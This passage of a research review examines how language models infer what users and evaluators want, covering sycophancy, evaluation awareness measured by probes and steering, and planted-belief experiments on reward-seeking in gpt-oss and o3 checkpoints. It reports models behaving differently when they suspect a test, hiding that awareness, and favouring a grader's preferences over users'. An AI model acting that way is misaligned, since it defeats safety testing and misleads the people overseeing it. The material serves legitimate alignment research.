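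Cheng and colleagues also found that people expect more objective information from an AI than from another person when they ask the same question. They argue that models learned from conversations between people and have not adjusted to this difference. If so, models systematically misjudge what their users want. But people who say they want objectivity may still give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a model that assumes users seek validation could earn their approval even when it is wrong about what they ask for. The study did not compare assistants with their base models, so preference training could also have contributed to the assumption.

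In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed a model's assumptions about its users without using human approval. They trained copies of Qwen3 32B on invented news articles, reports and forum threads about people who use AI. The documents covered the same tasks for every copy, but the users' motives differed between copies. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies.

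This suspicion was partly specific to people. In a game, the model could send up to $10 to a partner that might return some of the proceeds. After the partner had returned little in ten exchanges, the suspicious copy sent $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. So reading about users can change how a model judges people, even if nobody rates its answers.

The suspicious copy was also more likely to assume that users wanted validation, yet its replies were the least sycophantic. Inferring that a user wants validation is evidently not enough to make a model give it. The link Cheng and colleagues draw between this inference and sycophancy may depend on how the model regards the user, or on how training has shaped its response to the inference.

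### The same question from different people

Experiments that explicitly describe the user test only part of a model's skill at reading its evaluators. A model that gives a short answer when asked for one is following an instruction. If the user only mentions being a surgeon, the model has to work out what a surgeon might prefer. If the user doesn't mention a profession, the model also has to infer it from the wording of the message.

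An early study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan et al., 2024), found that every model tested gave worse answers to some users described as less educated or less fluent in English. The drop was largest for users who were both, and Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users. The study cites Perez et al. (2022) for the possibility that training on human preferences encourages this. A rater who can't spot an error won't penalise it, so accuracy may earn less reward with some raters than with others.

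If that explanation is right, the weaker answers result from models reading their evaluators. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that the pattern also mirrors human prejudice against non-native speakers, which a model could learn from ordinary text. Testing the base models with the same user descriptions would help to separate the two explanations.

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) used a subtler cue, the user's identity, in *user awareness in frontier models*. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, puts a logged-in user's email address in the model's context. The researchers varied this address and a note with the user's name and background, using 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The tasks had nothing to do with the user. In one, Claude had to say how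 it would act in a dilemma and how confident it was that it would really do so. In another, it had to grade another assistant's answer.

With well-known AI figures, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. These average effects are small, but some individual names had much larger ones. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence was 5 points lower, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Eight of the ten identities with the largest overall effect were AI safety researchers, who made up only 23 of the 280 identities. These findings describe how the models responded to the names and are not evidence about the people themselves.

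The invented employees had weaker effects in the same direction, so both the name and the employer seem to matter. Celebrities from other fields barely changed Claude's confidence, so fame alone doesn't explain the result. Askell's name lowered this kind of confidence in 22 of 24 models from several companies, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

Zhong and colleagues also tried stating that the user worked in AI alignment, without naming anyone. This changed the models' answers too, but they mentioned the user in their reasoning much more often than in the main experiment, where Claude's visible reasoning mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of trials. When the researchers switched reasoning off, the effects of this description shrank far more than the effects of recognised names. Recognising a person and responding to a stated description may therefore work through partly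 different processes.

Alignment researchers are plausible evaluators, so these results could mean that models have learned to treat likely judges differently. The names may instead just evoke the cautious way people write about AI safety. The experiment does not show that these researchers would prefer the changed answers. In a separate run on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, Askell ranked only 45th and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect. The difference might come from who evaluates each model, what text each was trained on, or the different software used in the two runs. Testing a base model with the same names would show how much of the effect comes from text alone.

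### Theory-of-mind tests before and after tuning

Approval training might improve a model's understanding of people in general, without improving its understanding of evaluators in particular. Theory-of-mind tests, which require working out what someone believes, can help to check this. In the false belief test, a character puts a book in a box and leaves, and someone else moves it to a basket. The character would be expected to look in the box. In the true belief version, the character watches the move and would be expected to look in the basket. Researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to "box" and "basket", so base models can take the test without answering a question.

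Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested 41 base and instruction-tuned models on 192 such passages in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026). Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, but instruction tuning had no significant effect. The base and instruction-tuned versions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 tied for the best score, 74.5%, which was below the human average of about 83%.

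In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested whether post-training acts as a "cooperative pressure", since it rewards models for coordinating with the user's point of view. This idea is close to the domestication hypothesis. They used the same passages with 17 models and found that instruction tuning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.4, a modest benefit that would raise a score of 60% to about 68%.

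The benefit was uneven, and the test itself has a weakness. It matters whether the last sentence says where the character "thinks" the object is or where the character goes to get it. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model scored as follows:

| Story | Character "goes to get" the object | Character "thinks" it is somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 54% | 94% |
| True belief | 90% | 19% |

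With "thinks", the model usually chose the original location even when the character had watched the move. Its 94% therefore came largely from a habit of choosing that location, probably because people often write "thinks" when someone is mistaken. Averaged over both kinds of story, it scored only 56% with "thinks". Instruction tuning made models less dependent on the verb, while training for reasoning made them more dependent.

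The OLMo 2 checkpoints give some evidence about the effects of each training stage. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that SFT and DPO improved answers about false beliefs, mostly in smaller models, but did not improve answers about true beliefs and sometimes made them worse. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) reports a marked gain after post-training in the 13-billion-parameter model on false-belief stories without "thinks", the version hardest to pass by habit. Yet the pretrained model also made mistakes about the character who had moved the object and so always knew where it was. Its answers about that character changed with what the other character had seen, so it was not reliably separating what the two characters knew.

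Better scores can also come from practice with the format. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) trained models on theory-of-mind problems and found that imitation often worked about as well as reinforcement learning. A model with half a billion parameters reached 88% on questions about what one character thinks another thinks, with four levels of nesting. A model that small more likely learned how the puzzles work than came to understand people deeply.

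*Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes predicting a partner's behavior from adapting to it. The chat versions of Llama 2 tended to be worse than the base versions at predicting what a partner would do next, but better at choosing their own actions in response. This resembles the reinforcement learning experiments in which models made better choices without forming more accurate beliefs. Models can also fail to use what they infer. *BASIS* (2026) found that telling models to work out a user's beliefs and take them into account generally improved their solutions, compared with just asking for a solution.

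If approval training improves social skill, the gain on these tests is small and depends heavily on wording. The tests would not detect a gain limited to reading evaluators, because nobody in the stories judges the model.

### The missing comparison

Researchers have rarely compared base and tuned versions of the same model on inferences about the user. The closest comparisons instead measure things like how much weight models give to claims from professors and unreliable strangers. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that, after post-training, the ratio of reliance on users' claims to reliance on documents fell from 1.19 to 0.85 in Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3. Post-training therefore doesn't simply make models give more weight to whatever the user says, but this comparison doesn't test what they infer about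 the user.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, provides a useful method. Laubrock took six base models and their post-trained versions and asked whether German texts came from a person or an AI. He compared the models' answers with probes of their internal activity, using a measure of sensitivity from psychology:

d′ = z(share of AI texts called AI) − z(share of human texts called AI).

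Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A score of zero means the model can't tell the two kinds of text apart, and a negative score means it tends to mistake each kind for the other.

The probes separated the human and AI texts well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. On another task, judging whether statements containing "not" were true, post-training improved answers that several base models had got wrong. In both tasks, it mainly changed how the answers used information the base model already had. In the two models with a checkpoint for each stage, the change in authorship judgments came during SFT. Classifiers given only the wording also separated the texts well, so Garg's caution applies to these probes too.

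The same method could test whether preference training makes a model better at reading its evaluators. The experiment would need messages from real people who had also chosen between pairs of answers, and the messages could not state the writers' traits or preferences. At each checkpoint, the model would predict which answer the writer chose. Base models would first see a few worked examples, so that they did not fail just because the format was unfamiliar. Probes would show whether the information was already present, and a classifier trained on wording alone would show how well the choices could be predicted from the text.

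The model would also need to make similar predictions about people who were not judging it, such as which of two films a reviewer preferred. If accuracy rose from 60% to 70% for evaluators and from 60% to 68% for other people, only two points of the gain would be specific to evaluators. Even those two points might come from practice at comparing answers. To check, the experimenter could train a second copy on the same messages and answers but shuffle the choices among the raters. That copy would get the same practice, but its training data would no longer link what a person wrote to what that person preferred. The experiment would show that learning from people's approval had made the model better at reading them only if the evaluator-specific gain were larger in the first copy than in the second.

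## Whether models can tell a test from ordinary use

A dog near forbidden food can usually see the person watching it, and a user who asks a model for advice is visible in the conversation. Safety testers, however, often write as if they were ordinary users, so evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, depends on signs that the situation is artificial.

### Ways of measuring it

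Researchers can show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. They can also look for unprompted remarks about being tested, for example by having a second model search the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Or they can use a probe to separate test prompts from ordinary ones by the model's internal activity. Aranguri's *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* suggests another measure, based on the probability the model assigns to a remark about testing.

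Each method of checking whether a model recognises a test can mislead. Asking the model raises the possibility of a test, so it may recognise one that it would have missed while working. Searching for remarks about being tested misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. A probe may respond to a feature common in tests, such as multiple-choice options, rather than to the model's recognition of a test.

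Researchers usually report results for questions and probes as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random test prompt scores as more test-like than a random ordinary one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(s_test > s_ordinary) + ½ · P(s_test = s_ordinary).

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfectly separating tests from ordinary use gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the transcripts are ranked, so a question that makes every transcript seem equally more test-like doesn't change it.

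### What models say when asked

Needham and colleagues published the first systematic benchmark in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The nine leading models they tested reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, which involve several steps and tools, according to *EvalDetectBench*. People did better on the full set, scoring about 0.92, according to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026). *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which used only chat transcripts, gives a human score of 0.819.

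*EvalDetectBench* updated the test in September 2026 with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies scored highest in its family: 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.83 for GPT-5.4. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

Some of this skill may have little to do with tests. Every model judged transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like ordinary use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The wording of the question also mattered, and a fixed set of questions lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. Nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

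Counting only unprompted remarks about being tested can make a model seem less aware of tests than its predecessor when it is more aware. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, after each interaction, whether it had been a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought up the possibility of a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

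The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort. This figure isn't comparable with those for Claude because the tests were different.

### Probes and remarks in six open models

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, from August 2026, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau compared what models represent internally with what they write. The study covered two sizes each of Qwen3 and Olmo 3, along with Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 49B.

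They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one described an ordinary setting (for example, a conversation with a real user) and the other described an evaluation. At each layer of the network, the probe is the average difference in internal activity:

v = (1/16) · Σ (a_ordinary − a_test).

The researchers scaled the vector v to length one, then scored each new prompt by how far a, the activity at its last token, lay along v. The new prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and MASK, an honesty benchmark.

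The best layer in every model had an AUROC above 0.7, but picking the best of dozens of layers favours high scores. Results varied widely between layers. Several layers in the Olmo models scored below chance, and Nemotron's probe worked only in the earliest layers, although averaging over all the prompt's tokens also gave some separation in its middle layers.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 rate each response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0, and most of the rest scored 1 (a weak or ambiguous sign).

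The probe scores barely predicted these ratings. The correlation stayed between -0.19 and 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models the highest correlation was no stronger than with random directions. A correlation would have been hard to detect, because every prompt came from the same benchmark and nearly every response had the same rating. Even so, neither measure can replace the other.

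The direction could still influence what the models wrote. Heidari and colleagues pushed the models' internal activity towards the test side, a technique known as steering. This raised the average rating by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. Steering the other way had little effect, since there were hardly any remarks to remove.

### Where the ability appears in training

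Heidari and colleagues compared Olmo 3 checkpoints from different training stages and found that probes could already separate test prompts from ordinary ones in the base models. Separation improved after SFT and then stayed about the same. The probes' directions also changed little after SFT. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was at least 0.998 between the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. It was lower between these checkpoints and the base model, at about 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter one.

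The share of responses with any sign of awareness also rose most clearly at SFT:

| Olmo 3 model | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

The base models answered without writing out their reasoning first, so they had fewer chances to mention a test. The effect of steering grew after each training stage in the 7B model, but not in the 32B model, where it was largest in the base model, weakened after SFT and grew again at the end.

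These findings count against the claim that approval training creates the ability to detect a test. The model already distinguished tests from ordinary use before any evaluator had scored it, and the largest improvement came from imitation training. The findings are weaker evidence about human approval, because it played no direct part in the DPO data for this version of Olmo.

Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, found a similar starting rate but larger changes later. They gave 444 prompts from safety tests, most of them harmful requests, to 32-billion-parameter checkpoints and collected eight responses per prompt. At the end of the text-prediction stage, about 1.2% of reasoning passages mentioned a possible test. The rate was much higher after SFT, fell sharply after DPO, and rose again during reinforcement learning, by a factor of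 about 1.5 on average across five benchmarks.

Imitation probably explains the rise at SFT. DeepSeek R1 wrote the SFT responses to 6,735 safety prompts that also appeared in the preference data, and 21% of those responses mentioned a possible test. In the preference data, the rate was 8% for chosen responses and 1.6% for rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that DPO reduced remarks about testing because even the chosen responses contained fewer of them than the SFT data. But a reader of *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* pointed out that DPO should have made these remarks more common, since the chosen responses contained more of them than the rejected ones. Some other difference between the chosen and rejected responses may have caused the fall. Heidari and colleagues did not find a fall at this stage in the 32B model, though they used different prompts and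 a different judge.

Reinforcement learning is a more plausible source of further growth. A model that spends this stage solving automatically graded problems works in conditions much like a test. The 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 and 3.1 differ only in that 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, yet it mentions tests roughly twice as often. The developers have not released the responses from this stage, so outside researchers can't check whether remarks about tests earned more reward or became common for another reason.

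Commercial models show a similar trend. According to *EvalDetectBench*, Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* adds that Claude Opus 4.5 ended at a similar level despite a different training procedure. Neither result shows which training stage was responsible.

### Benchmark text, artificial prompts and model size

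Models can also learn to recognise tests from their pretraining text, which may include benchmarks and papers and forum posts about them. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their answers, then had another model sort the explanations. In models under 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the explanations relied on the prompt's format or on artificial details such as mock websites. In the largest models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, this fell to about 60%, and about 35% of explanations relied on memories of specific benchmarks or reasoning about the prompt's purpose.

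A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but a second method gave a consistent result. Singh and Chaudhary traced two Phi-3 models' answers to individual tokens in the prompt. In the smaller model, 5% of the tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal, compared with about 45% in the larger one. The smaller model seems to have relied on a few telltale phrases.

Models can also recognise a test because it is artificial. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, probes of Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity correctly classified existing safety tests as tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that how plausible the task was mattered more than how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Removing instructions that told models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness of being tested, even in capable models. So a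 tester can sometimes make a test harder to recognise without changing the model.

The effect of model size is disputed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes on 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and reported that awareness grows with size along a power law. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use, and found only a weak trend, with AUROC rising by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of preference training. It also doesn't show whether tuned models are better at detecting tests or just more practised at answering questions.

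Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, showed that the trend in test awareness with model size can depend on how researchers word the prompts that define the probe. Noël paired each of six descriptions of a test with each of six descriptions of ordinary use to make 36 probes, kept the task text identical, and applied the probes to four sizes of Qwen2.5. Changing only the description of ordinary use moved the correlation between awareness and size from +0.94 to −0.82. Across all 36 probes, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

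Differences between models explained only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Most of the problem came from different prompts ranking the models differently, so averaging over many wordings would help, but adding more test questions would make little difference. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) had found the opposite relationship with size from the 2025 study, and both results fell within the range Noël produced. Better scores for newer commercial models come from asking the models, so this criticism doesn't apply to those scores directly. But companies change the training data and methods between releases as well as the size.

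### Format or a belief about being judged

A probe might only be detecting the format of benchmark questions. Devbunova tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by varying a prompt's purpose and format separately. For example, she rewrote real user requests as benchmark questions to get prompts with an ordinary purpose and a test-like format. She used the opening lines of a dialogue benchmark as casual prompts with a testing purpose.

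The usual method trains a probe on benchmark questions and casual user requests. Devbunova compared it with a probe trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share that each probe labelled as tests:

| Prompt | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | 0% | 100% |
| User request, casual format | 0% | 0% |
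| User request, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe evidently learned to detect the benchmark format. It did not label user requests as tests when they were made to sound formal but not laid out like a benchmark, so it was responding to structure rather than tone. The second probe suggests that the model's activity also contains information about where a prompt came from. But the researchers tested it on other prompts from the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognise those sources rather than a general sign of being tested. Neither probe labelled any prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests.

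The same weakness affects models' own answers. When Nayan and colleagues asked models to classify prompts in this design, the best AUROC was only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508, about the same as guessing.

There are two replies to the objection. Nayan and colleagues found that rewording test prompts reduced the accuracy of Gemma 2's answers from 57.5% to 33.8%, while probes of its internal activity still reached an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, the probes may have been detecting the subject matter, which the rewording preserved. Heidari and colleagues built their probes from pairs with the same content and style, so format can't easily explain the direction they found. Format could still affect the scores, because the benchmark and WildChat prompts differ in topic, style and length. Noël found that on another common test set, even a direction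 with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

A better check would use a model that signals when it classifies a conversation as a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 27B to do this by adding the symbol § to its answer, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. When the prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the share of answers with the symbol fell from 99.7% to 0.1% on one set of exam questions. The symbol therefore depended on more than the format of the questions.

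Probes built on the original model could not reliably predict when the symbol would appear. At the most informative position in the text, the best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four datasets. The probe built from the same kind of 16 prompt pairs that Heidari and colleagues used scored 0.485, slightly below chance. Yet steering along that direction raised the symbol's frequency on a safety benchmark from 5% to 41%, so a direction can evidently influence a model's judgment even if it predicts that judgment poorly.

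The specially trained model is an imperfect stand-in for ordinary models. It responded mostly to exam-like questions and rarely to safety tests unless the prompt announced an evaluation, so methods that fail to predict its symbol might still detect when a model suspects a safety test. But a high probe score on benchmark prompts is not good evidence that a model believes someone is judging it.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

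Safety tests become misleading if models behave better when they recognise a test. According to Bharadwaj and Kirk, researchers at Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that open models mentioned a possible test in roughly 3% to 6% of responses, and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses. If awareness caused the whole difference and unmentioned awareness had no effect, this awareness would raise the overall refusal rate by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. If 41.1% of responses showed awareness, as in Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the same differences would add 1.2 to 7.4 points.

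Awareness may not cause the whole difference, because the most blatantly harmful requests are more likely both to look like tests and to be refused. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore compared responses to the same request. The effect varied a lot between checkpoints but broadly increased during reinforcement learning.

Changing how a prompt describes the situation gives more direct evidence. Nayan and colleagues sent harmful requests to 35 models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. These opposite statements had nearly the same effect, so the models may have become more careful whenever the consequences sounded serious. Models that were better at identifying tests also tended to be less affected by the framing of harmful requests (ρ = −0.79).

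Steering experiments also differ in the size of the effect they find. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, found that changing test awareness significantly affected safety behaviour, but that the effect differed between models. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about tests had at most small effects on open models' answers.

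The kind of test a model suspects may explain part of the disagreement. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3 32B sometimes reasoned that a user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case, so its response evidently depended partly on what it thought the tester wanted. Real users also probe chatbots' limits, so some remarks that researchers count as evaluation awareness may accurately describe ordinary use.

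OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures in its own tests doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Training a model to stop mentioning tests would not solve this problem, because the model could still behave differently in tests without saying so. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to add optional type labels to Python code more often in tests than in ordinary use. After the researchers removed every detectable remark about testing from the models' reasoning, the gap between tests and ordinary use was still 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 points in another.

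## Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

A model that writes working code because its developers want it gives the same answers as one that does so because working code scores well. Their behaviour differs only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want, which developers try to prevent. Højmark and colleagues compare this with two well-known failures. An AI agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, where the coin always was. A classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

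Moving the coin would show what the agent had learned, and training it with coins in many places would correct the mistake. This remedy may not work on a reward-seeking model. If the model works out what each new grader rewards, it will score well on every new task, and training will have nothing to correct.

Pfungst faced a similar problem with Clever Hans and solved it by having people ask questions they couldn't answer themselves. Højmark and colleagues keep the task the same and change what the model believes about its grader. The more the model's behaviour follows the new belief, the more reward-seeking the model is.

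### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers train the model to hold the belief and never mention it in the prompt. Stating it in the prompt would be easiest, but the beliefs in these experiments are false and often odd, such as the claim that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of writing lists, so a model might not accept them. A capable model might also recognise the statement as part of a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

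One version of the experiment uses a choice that Python programmers often face. They can build a list in a single line, called a list comprehension, or with a loop that adds one item at a time. The experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's automated code grader rewards comprehensions, and another in which people who use coding assistants prefer loops.
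2. A language model turns each description into about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, company memos and academic papers.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model to predict the text of both sets of documents.
4. They train another copy on documents with the preferences swapped, so that the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions.
5. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses comprehensions.

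The documents describe what graders and users prefer but never how AI models behave, so that a copy can't pick up the style by imitating models it has read about.

Early attempts used documents about only one party, and the results were hard to interpret. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that an EU regulation required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply, so it used comprehensions. A helpful model could likewise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. Using documents in which the grader and the users have conflicting preferences rules out this explanation.

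The measure of reward-seeking is the gap between the two copies:

gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

R₁ is the share of answers with comprehensions when the grader rewards them, and R₂ is the share when the grader rewards loops. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative gap means it follows the users'. If the shares are 80% and 50%, the gap is about 1.4. On the logit scale, a rise from 95% to 98% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 73%, which allows for habits that are already strong. A gap of zero is ambiguous, because the model could be ignoring both preferences or weighting them equally.

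The researchers repeated the procedure with two other style choices, one between single and double quotation marks and one between two ways of handling errors. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, representing the developer, and against an invented EU law that they expected to matter least.

### Models with known loyalties

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each copy followed the preferences of the party it was trained to please. When the grader and the users swapped preferences, the copy trained to please the grader changed how often it used comprehensions by 81 percentage points.

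On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing copy slightly favoured the grader over users on average. The researchers attribute this to the copy rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the user-pleasing copy named users as its priority in only 82% of its answers to direct questions, whereas the other two copies named their own targets in 99% and 94%.

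But when the copies had to act on conflicting preferences, before any training on the invented documents, the user-pleasing copy followed its target 72% of the time, and the other two followed theirs 67% and 70% of the time. The method can therefore identify the grader as a model's target even when the model usually follows users. It did correctly detect that training had moved this copy towards users compared with the original model, so it is more trustworthy for measuring how training changes a model than for identifying whom a single model is trying to please.

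### Checkpoints from OpenAI's o3

Højmark and colleagues next studied four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run that was part of training o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The checkpoints had received no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies to cover every pair of parties, all three choices of style and both directions. The copies then worked through 14 coding evaluations, ten of which involved an ethical conflict, such as whether to disable a monitoring system, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

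The average gap in the grader's favour across the 14 evaluations grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with the users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The estimated probability of an increase was essentially 100% in all three cases. Comparisons that left out the grader changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to every party in the documents.

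The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved breaking a promise. On more realistic programming exercises, the probability of an increase was only 60% to 81%, depending on the rival. It was 17% when the grader competed with users on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma, so the gap more likely shrank there. Højmark and colleagues don't know why the results varied between tasks, but they suggest that some tasks may elicit less reward-seeking, or that the model may recall the documents less often while doing them.

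These probabilities account for the limited number of answers, but not for differences between training runs, because the researchers trained each copy only once. When they repeated one setting five times with a smaller model and an earlier version of the method, the results stayed within 4 to 6 percentage points of one another. But any two of these runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger.

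### Remembering the grader or preferring it

The later checkpoints also mentioned preferences from the documents more often in their reasoning, which suggests a simpler explanation for the growing gap. Among the answers with the longest reasoning on the ten ethical tasks, the share that mentioned such a preference rose from about 1% at the earliest checkpoint to 11% at the latest. On the tasks where the researchers counted these mentions by party, nearly all were about the grader rather than the users, the leadership or EU law. The model may therefore have recalled only the grader's preference and followed it without noticing any conflict.

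Højmark and colleagues reply that all four checkpoints could say what the grader preferred when asked directly, and that their recall of the other parties' preferences did not change systematically over training. The gap also grew among answers whose reasoning correctly recalled a preference from the documents, although this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers on each of the ten ethical tasks. Most of the answers it kept probably mention only the grader, so this check can't show what the model would do with both preferences in mind.

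Which preferences a model recalls may depend on whom it tries to please. The copy of gpt-oss-120b that was loyal to OpenAI's leadership recalled EU law's preference only 27% of the time when it had also learned the leadership's opposing preference. When it was trained only on the documents about EU law, it recalled that preference 100% of the time. If o3 forgets users for the same reason, its selective memory is part of its reward-seeking.

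A model might also associate the word "grader" with coding style more readily than it does "user" or "leadership", especially if it has become a better programmer. The researchers suggest testing this by making the grader's preferences conflict with Python's official style guide, but have not done so. They point out that the gap also grew on most of the ethical tasks, which are less like routine programming. Those tasks still required writing code, so this result only partly answers the objection.

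### When the prompt states the preference

Højmark and colleagues also put the grader's preference in the prompt and got a different result for o3. Both the early and late checkpoints moved towards the grader's preference, but the late one did not consistently move more. When the preferences were in the user's message and the grader competed with users, swapping the preferences changed the early checkpoint's style by 56 points and the late one's by 69. When the grader competed with OpenAI's leadership, the changes were 50 and 48 points. When the preferences were in instructions with higher priority than the user's message, the early checkpoint's style changed more.

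The researchers think the late checkpoint reasoned too much about the test's purpose for its answers to be a reliable measure. It was also generally worse at following instructions in a prompt, which would make it respond less to any party. Such a test can be fragile. GPT-5.5, a newer model, favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points, but adding a short label that hinted at a hidden test changed these gaps to −9 and −5.

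This is a good reason to distrust the prompt-based results, but it doesn't show that the document-based results are right. The prompt-based method also passed a check with models told to please a particular party. Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking to grow during training, and they favour the document-based method partly because its results match that expectation. They acknowledge that the prompt-based results would fit either a real decline in reward-seeking or an increase hidden by more reasoning about the test.

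So far, training has planted beliefs in models without making them suspicious. Automated searches of about 80,000 responses, followed by manual checks, found only one that expressed doubt about whether the planted information was true. The searches could detect only doubts that a model wrote down. In a forum discussion of the work, one of the researchers said that more capable models might recognise false documents, and that developers could probably train current models to do so.

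### A promise to a supervisor

Coding style choices are harmless, so the researchers also tested whether beliefs about the grader affect honesty. In one task, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a program, but a supervisor grants the necessary access only if the model promises never to use that tool. The model has to choose between keeping its promise and completing the task.

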